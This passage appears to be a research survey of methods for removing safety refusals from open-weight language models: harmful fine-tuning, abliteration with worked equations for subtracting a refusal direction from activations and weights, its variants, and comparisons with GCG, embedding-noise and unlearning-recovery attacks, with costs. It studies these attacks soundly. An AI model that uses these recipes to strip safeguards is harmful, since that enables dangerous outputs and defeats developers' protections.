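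A model's activations still distinguish harmful from harmless text after the opening words of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn partway through harmful answers and examined the activations at those tokens. The longer the answer, the more clearly these activations separated harmful text from harmless text. The information needed to stop is apparently present in the model, but it continues the harmful answer anyway.

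The most direct test of whether fine-tuning erases this recognition comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using only harmless data. For each original model, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a request is harmful. They then applied these probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Retraining the probes would have shown only that the information was still somewhere in the model.

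In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. At the last token of the request, the old probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 92 per cent of the harmful ones. The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the fixed text between the request and the model's answer. The separation between the two kinds of request fell there to a median of 38 per cent of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, and to 87 per cent in the rest. Versions with less of the original separation remaining tended to answer more harmful requests (rank correlation −0.87).

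This is strong evidence that the models had not forgotten what a harmful request looks like. It also fits the emphasis on the start of the answer, because the damage appears where the model computes its first word. However, a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. The experiments also used harmless data, whereas an attacker would normally use harmful data. Cao and colleagues do cite earlier work that found the recognition nearly unchanged after harmful fine-tuning.

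Their results also narrow the 2023 warning about harmless data. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions they tested across seven of the models, and other general instructions usually did too. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly did not. One plausible reason is that general instructions teach a model to start helping with any request, while mathematics problems teach it how to answer mathematics problems. But mathematics problems did weaken refusals in one model, OLMo 2 13B, by 23 to 35 points, so the kind of data doesn't by itself determine whether refusals weaken.

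### Larger and newer models

Later experiments have found no sign that size or newer safety training protects a model. Murphy and colleagues report that as few as ten harmful examples can remove refusals almost entirely, and that fine-tuning an open-weight model took them 15 minutes on average. Their main contribution concerns the quality of the answers, which they measured with StrongREJECT, a test in which a judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

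Plain harmful fine-tuning often did only moderately well by this standard, with GPT-4o scoring about 0.35. When the training also included a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals, nearly every model scored close to the maximum. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge kept roughly their original MMLU scores, while GPT-4.1 mini's score fell somewhat. So fine-tuning can produce detailed harmful answers from a model that is still capable, but plain harmful fine-tuning may not be enough.

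Murphy and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that worked better as ordinary prompts tended to work better when built into the training. An attacker could therefore choose what to train on by first testing handwritten prompts, which takes little effort. However, the correlation is based on only a few jailbreaks.

The same research group had run into the problem of quality earlier in 2025, in *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The model had refused nearly everything before fine-tuning, but afterwards its harmfulness score was over 80 per cent. Another version refused only 1.7 per cent of requests, and an automated judge scored it higher, at over 93 per cent. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it was the more damaged model. It had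 stopped reasoning altogether, and its answers had become much worse.

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a difficult science test. In February 2026, according to SC Media's *Single prompt can undermine AI safety, Microsoft researchers find*, a Microsoft team weakened the safeguards of 15 models by training each on a single prompt. Microsoft (2026) presents this as a concern for anyone who adapts a model after its release, whether or not they mean harm.

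### The safety gap

A model that complies with everything but knows nothing is not very dangerous, and neither is a knowledgeable model that reliably refuses. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine the two in one number:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects that the model gets right. The questions are harmless, and the software takes whichever of the four options the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so refusals don't affect the score. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. To calculate the safety gap, multiply accuracy by compliance before and after someone removes the safeguards, then subtract the first product from the second.

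They measured the gap on biology in five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, after fine-tuning each on 51 harmful examples. Accuracy rose with size from about 55 to 85 per cent, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance was usually below 5 per cent before fine-tuning and as high as 95 per cent afterwards. If compliance rose from 5 to 95 per cent in both the smallest and the largest model, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest (0.55 × 0.90) and 0.77 for the largest (0.85 × 0.90). Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

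The gap widens mainly because larger models know more. Their safeguards aren't necessarily easier to remove. Before removal, the product stays low at almost every size, which means that a developer who tests only the safeguarded model would see little difference between a small model and a large one. (Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, because it complied with many dangerous requests from the start.)

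The measure is rough. A fully compliant model with no knowledge would score 0.25, because random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate the danger. The measure may also understate the danger because, according to *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the small datasets may not reveal everything a model can do.

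Multiple-choice accuracy also misses some of the damage from fine-tuning. On 100 harmless trivia questions that required written answers, the fine-tuned Llama models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Removing the refusal direction caused almost no such loss. MMLU is also a multiple-choice test, so Llama 2 70B and most of the OpenAI models may have lost some ability even though they kept their MMLU scores. An attacker who wants good written answers may have to choose the training data carefully or use a larger model.

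### What fine-tuning cannot supply

Removing refusals gives an attacker access only to what the model can already do. If the model can't find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, ten examples of compliance will not teach it to. More training can add abilities, but it is much more expensive, and OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss-120b give some idea of how much it can add.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it further on biology using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software, specialist data and a web browser. They also trained it on hacking competitions. The model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year, on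 all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. It also did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that task. Letting several copies of the model vote on each answer did not help.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the model did not reach the company's "High" capability level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release it. An outside organisation, SecureBio, ran four more biology tests, with somewhat less reassuring results. The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average.

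These tests give an upper limit on what one model could do in August 2025. An attacker who wants a more capable assistant can wait until someone publishes a better open-weight model, then remove its refusals for a few dollars instead of paying for months of specialist training.

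## Removing the refusal direction

Harmful fine-tuning needs gradients and at least a few examples of the answers the attacker wants, but abliteration needs neither. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that chat models largely stop refusing harmful requests when a single direction is removed from their activations. An attacker can find this direction by comparing the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and remove it with a short calculation.

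### Finding the direction

For every token, a model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the vector that represents the token, and each layer adds another vector to it. The layer's attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP processes each token separately.

Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through each model. They recorded the residual stream at the fixed tokens between the request and the answer, where the model works out how to begin. If μ is the average vector for the harmful requests and ν the average for the harmless ones, the difference is

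d = μ − ν.

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to individual requests, such as their exact subjects, and keeps the overall difference between the two groups.

Every layer and token position gives a different d, so Arditi and colleagues tested all the candidates on further requests. They kept the one whose removal reduced refusals most, provided that adding it caused refusals and removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless requests. This took about an hour for the largest models.

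### The subtraction

Dividing d by its length gives r, a vector of length 1 that points the same way. The edit replaces every vector x in the residual stream with

x′ = x − r(r·x).

The dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r. Real models use vectors with thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 1). Then r·x = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, so the edit subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08). The new vector has no component along r, since 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0. The edit preserves the part of x at right angles to r, which is why it can remove refusals and leave most other information intact.

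Arditi and colleagues made this subtraction at every layer and token, so that later layers could not restore the direction. When they instead added d to the activations for harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction stops refusals and adding it causes them, which is much better evidence than a correlation.

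### Writing the change into the weights

An attacker can avoid repeating the subtraction in every run by changing the weights once. A layer adds to the residual stream by multiplying some vector by a matrix W, and the attacker can replace W with

W′ = W − r(rᵀW),

where rᵀ is r written as a row. This makes the same subtraction from every column of W, so nothing that the altered matrix produces has a component along r.

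Suppose the next layer in the toy example would add (1, 2). The component of (1, 2) along r is 2.2, so the altered layer adds (1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24), and the stream goes from (1.44, −1.08) to (1.12, −0.84). Leaving the layer unaltered and subtracting the stream's component along r afterwards gives the same result. The stream first becomes (2.44, 0.92), which also has a component of 2.2 along r, and subtracting (1.32, 1.76) leaves (1.12, −0.84).

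The two methods match exactly only if the attacker alters every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that supplies the starting vectors.

### Results on 13 models

The tests covered 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The original models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and removing the direction disabled refusal in each family. Removing it from a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing. Volkov's fine-tuning cost even less for a model of that size, so abliteration, though simpler, is not clearly cheaper. On one standard set of requests, abliteration did about as well as GCG on the Qwen models, even though GCG searched for a new suffix for each request.

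A model that doesn't refuse won't necessarily give a harmful answer. The altered Llama 3 70B, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, said it was happy to help, then explained that the Earth is round. When asked for bomb-making instructions, the altered Gemma 7B gave a recipe that mixed baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which is roughly how a bath bomb is made. Arditi and colleagues therefore scored refusals and harmful content separately.

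They also ran general benchmarks before and after the edit. GSM8K contains school math problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions on topics where misconceptions are common. The table gives the changes for the largest model in each family.

| Change in score (percentage points) | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
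| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Scores on MMLU and GSM8K fell by less than one point on average across all 13 models. The largest single drop was 6.3 points, for Qwen 7B on GSM8K.

TruthfulQA scores fell for all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and by about 3.2 on average. This is very unlikely to be noise, since the chance of all 13 falling would be about 1 in 8,000 if rises and falls were equally likely and the models independent. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the test covers topics close to those that models refuse, including conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. A model that has lost its safeguards may be more likely to accept a false premise.

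### What an adversarial suffix does to the same direction

Arditi and colleagues also examined how an adversarial suffix like those GCG produces works inside a model. They found a suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B, then ran each of 128 harmful requests through the model three times, once unchanged, once with the suffix, and once with a random string of the same length. At the last token before the answer, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the unchanged requests and those with the random string. With the adversarial suffix, they pointed along it about as little as for harmless requests.

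The suffix seems to work by diverting attention from the request. The researchers identified the eight attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally draw their information from the request, but with the suffix present they drew it mostly from the suffix and contributed much less to the refusal direction.

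On this model, then, the suffix indirectly had the same effect as the subtraction. That gives a mechanical reason why someone with the weights, who can do the subtraction directly, might not bother to search for a suffix. However, the evidence comes from one very small model and one suffix, and Arditi and colleagues don't offer it as a full explanation of how suffixes work.

### One direction or several

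In the simplest version of the single-direction account, a model refuses when its activations extend far enough along r and complies otherwise. Later work has complicated this account in several ways.

Zero may be the wrong value to aim for. The subtraction sets the component along r to zero, but the activations for ordinary harmless requests may have some other typical value. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, proposed setting the component to its average for harmless requests:

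x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·ν).

"Affine" means linear with a constant added, and the last term is the constant. In the toy example, suppose harmless requests have an average component of 1 along r. The corrected edit then gives (1.44, −1.08) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.04, −0.28), whose component along r is also 1.

Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten models. The correction mattered most on an RWKV model, which processes text through a recurrent network instead of attention. Plain subtraction made that model produce strings of random characters, but with the affine version it produced coherent text. The simple method therefore may not work on new designs. The affine version still uses one direction.

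Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that there is only one. Instead of comparing averages, they used gradient descent to learn a direction with three properties: removing it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then extended the search to whole sets of directions of the form

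λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero,

where the b's are at right angles to one another. Such a set is called a cone. With two b's it is a quarter of a plane, and every direction in that quarter controls refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions.

Removing one direction changes what later layers compute, so it can change how strongly another direction appears, even when the two are at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that do not affect each other this way, which they take as evidence that distinct mechanisms produce refusal.

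Removing the learned directions also had milder side effects. On Qwen 2.5 14B, removing the direction found by comparing averages lowered the TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while removing the learned one lowered it only to 67.9. Across seven models, the drop was on average 40 per cent smaller with the learned direction. Part of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw on this test may therefore come from estimating the direction imprecisely, although removing the learned direction still lowered the score in every model.

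An average can also hide differences between requests. Requests for malware and disinformation both count towards μ, but the model may represent the reasons for refusing them differently. In *WRDO*, Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each request and learned how much weight to give each one. On three models, the weighted combination removed refusals more effectively than the plain average.

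An attacker may still need to remove only one direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of adding or removing one, two, three or five directions at a time in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough, and more made little difference. Several different directions each worked about equally well on their own. Removing three or more began to make Qwen's text incoherent.

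When Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse everything, however, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, five directions did not fully capture these refusals. The study tested only two fairly small models, with 50 requests per condition, but the distinction between instructed refusals and those that safety training produces helps to settle the dispute. The number of directions matters to an attacker only if removing one isn't enough. Models can represent refusal in a complicated way and still be easy to attack if the refusals that safety training produces depend on something that any of several simple edits disrupts.

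### Harmfulness and refusal

The method does not show that the "refusal direction" represents refusal specifically. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests that the models refused with harmless ones that they answered, so the two groups differed in both harmfulness and refusal. The difference between the groups' average activations could represent either. The researchers acknowledge this and say that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger".

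Other work suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) cites Zhao and colleagues, who found that jailbreaks suppress the representation of refusal without changing the model's internal assessment of harm. This would reconcile the suffix experiment with an earlier finding that adversarial suffixes barely alter a model's representation of harmfulness. It also matches Cao and colleagues' finding that models with weakened refusals still recognise harmful requests.

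The choice of harmless requests also matters. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes an experiment by Petrov in which the harmless requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones, and the resulting direction did not control refusal. The direction found by the ordinary method may therefore reflect differences in topic as well as harmfulness.

This uncertainty matters more to researchers than to attackers, who only need the edit to work. But what the direction represents may affect the quality of the answers. Removing the model's understanding of what is dangerous could make it worse at dangerous tasks, while removing only the refusal would leave that knowledge available.

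### Reasoning models

Arditi and colleagues studied chat models that start answering immediately, so whether the model refuses has to be settled within the first few words. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought first, and whether they refuse may be settled at any point in it.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They gave each model 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, generated five chains of thought per request, and then generated five answers from each chain. Answers that followed the same chain of thought agreed much more often than answers to the same request in general. What the model wrote while reasoning therefore affected whether it refused.

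In a small Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, the first sentence of the chain of thought often determined whether the model complied or refused. One opening could lead to compliance in almost every run, while another with nearly the same meaning led to refusal in every run. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety rules, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

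Removing a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also harmed capabilities more, typically lowering reasoning benchmark scores by 5 to 30 per cent of their original value. A single direction probably can't separate refusal from reasoning as cleanly when both take place in the same chain of thought.

Fine-tuning may therefore be the better attack on these models. OpenAI's reinforcement learning did not lower gpt-oss-120b's science score, but OpenAI used a larger model and a much more elaborate procedure, so the comparison is only suggestive.

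### Side effects of different methods

Several tools now automate abliteration. Some make a single pass through the model, while others try many versions of the edit and keep the best. Some restore each row of weights to its original magnitude after the subtraction, to limit unintended changes.

In December 2025, Young ran four such tools on 16 models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. Complete benchmark scores from before and after the edit were available for three tools on three models. General knowledge barely changed, but mathematics sometimes suffered badly:

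| GSM8K score (per cent) | Original | Automated search | Single pass, tool A | Single pass, tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

The automated search lowered mathematics scores by 7.8 points on average, and the two single-pass tools lowered them by 0.1 and 0.3. Most of the difference comes from Yi, which lost 18.8 points with one tool and gained 1.5 with another. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap inside the model. The single-pass results make this less likely as a general explanation, because the same model kept its mathematical ability when a different tool edited it.

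Young's comparison has a serious gap because it reports how many refusals remained only for the automated search, which left between 2 and 54 out of 100 depending on the model. The tools that did less harm may have done so partly because they removed fewer refusals. Young also ran each tool only once, with its default settings, so a little tuning could change the ranking.

The damage is usually modest, however. In Young's larger study of November 2026, the average score on five benchmarks changed by −4.2 to +0.9 points across 42 edited models. This agrees with the trivia results of Dombrowski and colleagues, where abliteration did much less damage than fine-tuning. An attacker can also run a benchmark on the edited model and try another method if the score is poor.

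Benchmarks may miss subtler changes. Young mentions a study in which abliterated models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had never provoked refusals. In another study, removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. As with fine-tuning, the attack makes the model more compliant but hardly more capable.

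### Newer models

Safety training has changed since 2024, and some researchers have designed training methods to make refusals survive this kind of edit. A developer who built a newer removal method reports that subtracting a direction works well on older models but increasingly fails on recent ones. The newer method adjusts the matrices, without estimating a direction, until the model's internal outputs on harmful requests resemble those on harmless requests, which it keeps fixed.

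Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release. Young applied three or four direction-based methods and the newer method to each model, with the same number of attempts and the same limit on how far the edit could change the model's predictions. An AI judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful requests that were not used in the search. The last column below shows the result for the most effective of these methods on each model, chosen with hindsight, so it somewhat overstates an attacker's likely success.

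| Older and newer release | Refusals before the edit (per cent) | Average change between releases after direction-based removal (points) | Fewest refusals after any method (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 3.8 27B | 77, 90 | +11 | 4, 14 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 88, 89 | +5 | 27, 1 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | 83, 84 | +37 | 4, 11 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | 56, 74 | −1 | 4, 4 |
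| Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3.5 4B | 72, 88 | +17 | 5, 18 |

Removal did not become harder in every case. The developer's report best fits the two OLMo models. Direction-based methods left far more refusals in the newer model than in the older one, but the newer method did not. This may be because training on more varied refusals spreads them over more directions. An experiment on a smaller OLMo model supports this explanation, but Young did not measure it.

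The simplest direction-based edit had no effect on Gemma 4 31B, leaving refusals at 90 per cent, while the newer method cut them to under 1 per cent. Testing only one of these methods would therefore have made the model seem either unusually robust or unusually weak.

Gemma and OLMo are difficult partly because they rescale the output of each part of a layer before adding it to the residual stream, so editing weights is no longer equivalent to editing activations. In the toy example, the altered layer produced (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along r. If the model then doubles the first number, the result is (−0.64, 0.24), whose component along r is −0.19. Correcting one method for this rescaling reduced refusals further in all four Gemma and OLMo models, but it lowered Gemma 4 31B's average benchmark performance by 21 points.

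Young ran each method only once on the larger models. On the smallest pair, a second run with a different random seed changed the refusal rate by a median of 9 points and a maximum of 25. Only the OLMo increase was distinguishable from this variation under both of Young's estimates of it. The Gemma increase also depended on the choice of test requests, as it came entirely from requests for malicious code and became a decrease on the public test sets. Young also switched reasoning off, so the results don't show whether the problems that Yamaguchi and colleagues found persist in newer models.

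The edit took little computing time, even where the newer model kept more refusals. A search took a median of 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU with a direction-based method and 81 minutes with the newer method. The remaining refusals may reflect the limits Young set more than the models' resistance. For Qwen 3.8 27B, altered copies that other people had already published refused 1.4 per cent of the requests, compared with 14.0 per cent for Young's best version. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figures were 0.7 and 10.8 per cent. The published copies' average benchmark scores were within one point of the original models' scores.

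## Measured comparisons of the attacks

The argument against white-box prompts holds only if changing a model takes fewer resources and works better than searching for a prompt. Figures from separate papers suggest that it does, but those papers used different models, requests and judges. A few research teams have run both kinds of attack on the same models. Their results mostly favour changing the model, though the margin depends heavily on how well the researchers ran GCG and which resources they counted.

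### Edited weights and optimised suffixes

Arditi and colleagues compared permanent abliteration with GCG on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests that comes with its own judge model. The requests covered subjects such as hacking, illegal drugs, harassment and disinformation. For abliteration, they used one weight edit for all the requests. They reported two results for GCG, one with a new suffix for each request and one with a single universal suffix, both with the model's default system prompt.

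| Requests answered (per cent) | Edited weights, default system prompt | Edited weights, no system prompt | GCG, one suffix per request | GCG, universal suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 | 75.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 | 5.5 |

On the Qwen models, the refusal-removal edit and per-request GCG succeeded about equally often. The 0.3-point gap on Qwen 7B amounts to less than one request out of 159. On Llama 2, GCG did better than the edit at every model size when the system prompt was kept. GCG also did far better than handwritten jailbreaks, which succeeded on 28 per cent of requests with Qwen 7B but almost never with Llama 2.

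A system prompt is text that a developer or operator places before the conversation. Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines. HarmBench's rules keep it in place, which makes sense for testing a chatbot on a company's server, where users can't remove it. Someone who runs their own copy controls all the text the model receives and can leave the system prompt out. The first column of results therefore describes an unlikely attacker, who edits the model's weights but keeps its safety instructions. Without those instructions, the edited Llama 2 models answered 61 to 80 per cent of requests.

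These results don't show whether editing or GCG is the better attack on Llama 2 7B. Editing scored 79.9 without the system prompt, while GCG scored 34.5 with it. Arditi and colleagues did not report GCG's results without the system prompt, which would probably have been higher. Zou and colleagues had reported much higher rates for GCG on this model, though with other requests and another way of judging answers.

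It is also unclear why the system prompt protects an edited Llama 2 so well. Arditi and colleagues found that the prompt's wording alone did not seem to explain the effect, and suggested that model families may differ in how they respond to system-level instructions. Wang and colleagues later found that one direction doesn't fully capture refusals that a model has been told to make, which may be part of the explanation. The edit could remove the model's trained habit of refusing but leave its ability to follow an instruction to refuse.

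### Comparisons from 2026

Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, ran several attacks on six open-weight models, all on the same type of GPU. They put 100 harmful requests to each model 20 times and counted a request as answered if any of the 20 answers was harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the answers, and the researchers read every one it labelled unsafe.

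The table shows four of the six models. The other two answered at least 97 per cent of the requests without any attack, so including them in the averages would make every method look more effective than it is. I-GCG is the improved version of GCG, "optimised vectors" is an embedding-space attack, and neuron pruning disables individual neurons that seem to cause refusals.

| Requests answered (per cent) | No attack | I-GCG | Optimised vectors | Neuron pruning | Refusal direction removed |
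|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 44 | 58 | 87 | 92 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 65 | 75 | 92 | 96 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13 | 78 | 95 | 96 | 94 |
| GLM-4 9B | 56 | 77 | 88 | 93 | 93 |

Removing the refusal direction beat I-GCG on all four, by 16 to 48 points. I-GCG was also slower, taking about 12 minutes per request on average and 29 minutes on Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the time for direction removal and pruning went into preparing the model once, after which each request took about a minute or less.

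Dubey and colleagues got the best results with their own new attack, which adds random noise to the vectors that represent the request and tries again until a harmful answer appears. It worked on every request with every model, usually within a minute, without gradients or any change to the weights. They let it continue past 20 tries on the hardest requests, up to 160 in one case, but they say that extra tries did not help the other methods. Changing the weights may therefore not be the best attack for someone with a private copy. This result is not evidence for GCG, because the noise attack needs control of the running program and produces no text that would work elsewhere. With the noise attack, the attacker also has to sort through many refusals and much nonsense, whereas a changed model usually answers the first time.

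These models are all small, and none is newer than 2025. For Llama 3.1 8B, at least, other researchers have found similar results for abliteration. Kuo and colleagues got it to answer 85 to 97 per cent of requests on three test sets, compared with 5 to 13 per cent without an attack, although they counted the best of 96 variants for each request. (A fixed prefill reached only 10 to 20 per cent.)

The results for GCG vary much more. In Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's tests, per-request GCG on Llama 3.1 8B did barely better than no attack. They warn that their version may be weak, partly because it stopped early when it was making no progress. They also list five published success rates for GCG on Llama 2 7B, all on the same set of requests: 88, 68, 43, 33 and 24 per cent. Researchers who want their new attack to look good have little reason to spend weeks tuning GCG for comparison. Any single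 figure for how far another method beats GCG is therefore unreliable, but only a large error could explain the whole gap on Llama 3.1 8B.

Some prompt attacks succeed almost as often as attacks that alter the model's internal workings. In *Jailbreaking the Matrix*, Pramanik, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that switches off the attention heads with the most influence on the model's next word and shifts its activations in another direction. On Llama 3.1 70B and the HarmBench requests, two AI judges put its success rate at 97 and 94 per cent. The best of eight rival attacks, a prompt attack, scored 91 and 88 per cent. On another set of requests, one of the judges scored the prompt attack very slightly higher. The activation attack needed about two attempts per request, and the prompt attack about eight.

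Pramanik and colleagues were testing their own method and did not include GCG. Their example of a successful attack is also unconvincing, because the model's answer is a rambling paragraph that would be of little practical use. Still, the result suggests that on a large model, the success rate of a strong prompt attack can come within a few points of that of an attack on the activations. If so, the case for changing the model has to rest on cost and convenience as well as success rates.

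### Recovering suppressed knowledge

The largest comparison concerns unlearning rather than refusals. Developers sometimes use unlearning to try to make a model forget dangerous facts, so that it has nothing harmful to reveal even if it complies. Che and colleagues tested which attacks could recover those facts. They trained Llama 3 8B with eight unlearning methods and saved eight versions from each training run. They also included one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models.

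The unlearning methods targeted biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, as measured by the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio. The original Llama 3 8B answered 70 per cent of the questions correctly. The best version from each unlearning method scored between 24 and 32 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

They then tried 11 attacks on every model. Five changed only the input:

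- GCG
- AutoPrompt, the older method on which GCG builds
- a search guided by how predictable the text is to the model, without gradients
- a method in which a second language model writes and revises the prompt
- a prompt written by hand

The other six were tampering attacks. Two optimised changes to the model's internal numbers, one at the vectors that represent words and the other at a later layer. One pruned the weights. The other three fine-tuned the model, one on unrelated text, one on biology papers using LoRA, and one on biology papers by training every weight.

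Each attack had to work for all the questions at once. A prompt tuned to one multiple-choice question might force the model to output a particular letter, whether or not the model could answer the question. A universal prompt can't succeed this way, because the correct letter changes from question to question.

For each of the 65 models, Che and colleagues compared the better of the two biology fine-tuning methods with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64. They repeated the comparison with a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the team members from the institute knew how that attack worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

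These counts include ties and narrow wins, so they are a poor measure of the size of the difference, which was large. For the best version from each of the eight unlearning methods, the strongest input attack raised the biology score by 1 to 14 points. The strongest tampering attack raised it by 31 to 47 points for seven of the methods and by only 8 points for the eighth, which had badly damaged the model's ability to write fluently.

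The experiments largely rule out the possibility that fine-tuning on biology papers teaches the model the answers instead of recovering them. In one run, Che and colleagues took a single training step on 64 texts about harmless biology, and scores rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless material can't have taught the model that much about dangerous biology, so the model must still have had most of the knowledge.

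Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. The 65 models are not independent tests, because they all descend from Llama 3 8B and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs. GCG also searched less than it did in Zou and colleagues' work. It ran for 10 to 50 rounds instead of 500 and tested at most a tenth as many candidate suffixes. A longer search might have recovered more, but it would also have used more compute.

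Che and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on refusals, which bears more directly on open-weight models with ordinary safeguards. They tested nine published variants of Llama 3 8B, eight with some form of refusal training and one that its creator had trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning on 16 or 64 examples of compliance did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks on all eight models with refusal training, but not on the ninth, which had no refusals to remove.

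Fine-tuning did not generally outperform Cascade, a private attack from Haize Labs that uses several turns of conversation. The comparison was not quite fair, since the fine-tuned models had only one turn to answer. But it shows that a sophisticated input attack can match a quick round of fine-tuning, at least on a model of this size.

### How much computation each attack takes

Che and colleagues also counted the forward and backward passes each attack used. A forward pass runs the model on some text, and a backward pass calculates the gradient.

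| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| Prompts written by a second model | 1,920 | 0 |
| Search guided by predictability | 630 | 0 |
| Optimised vectors or activations | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

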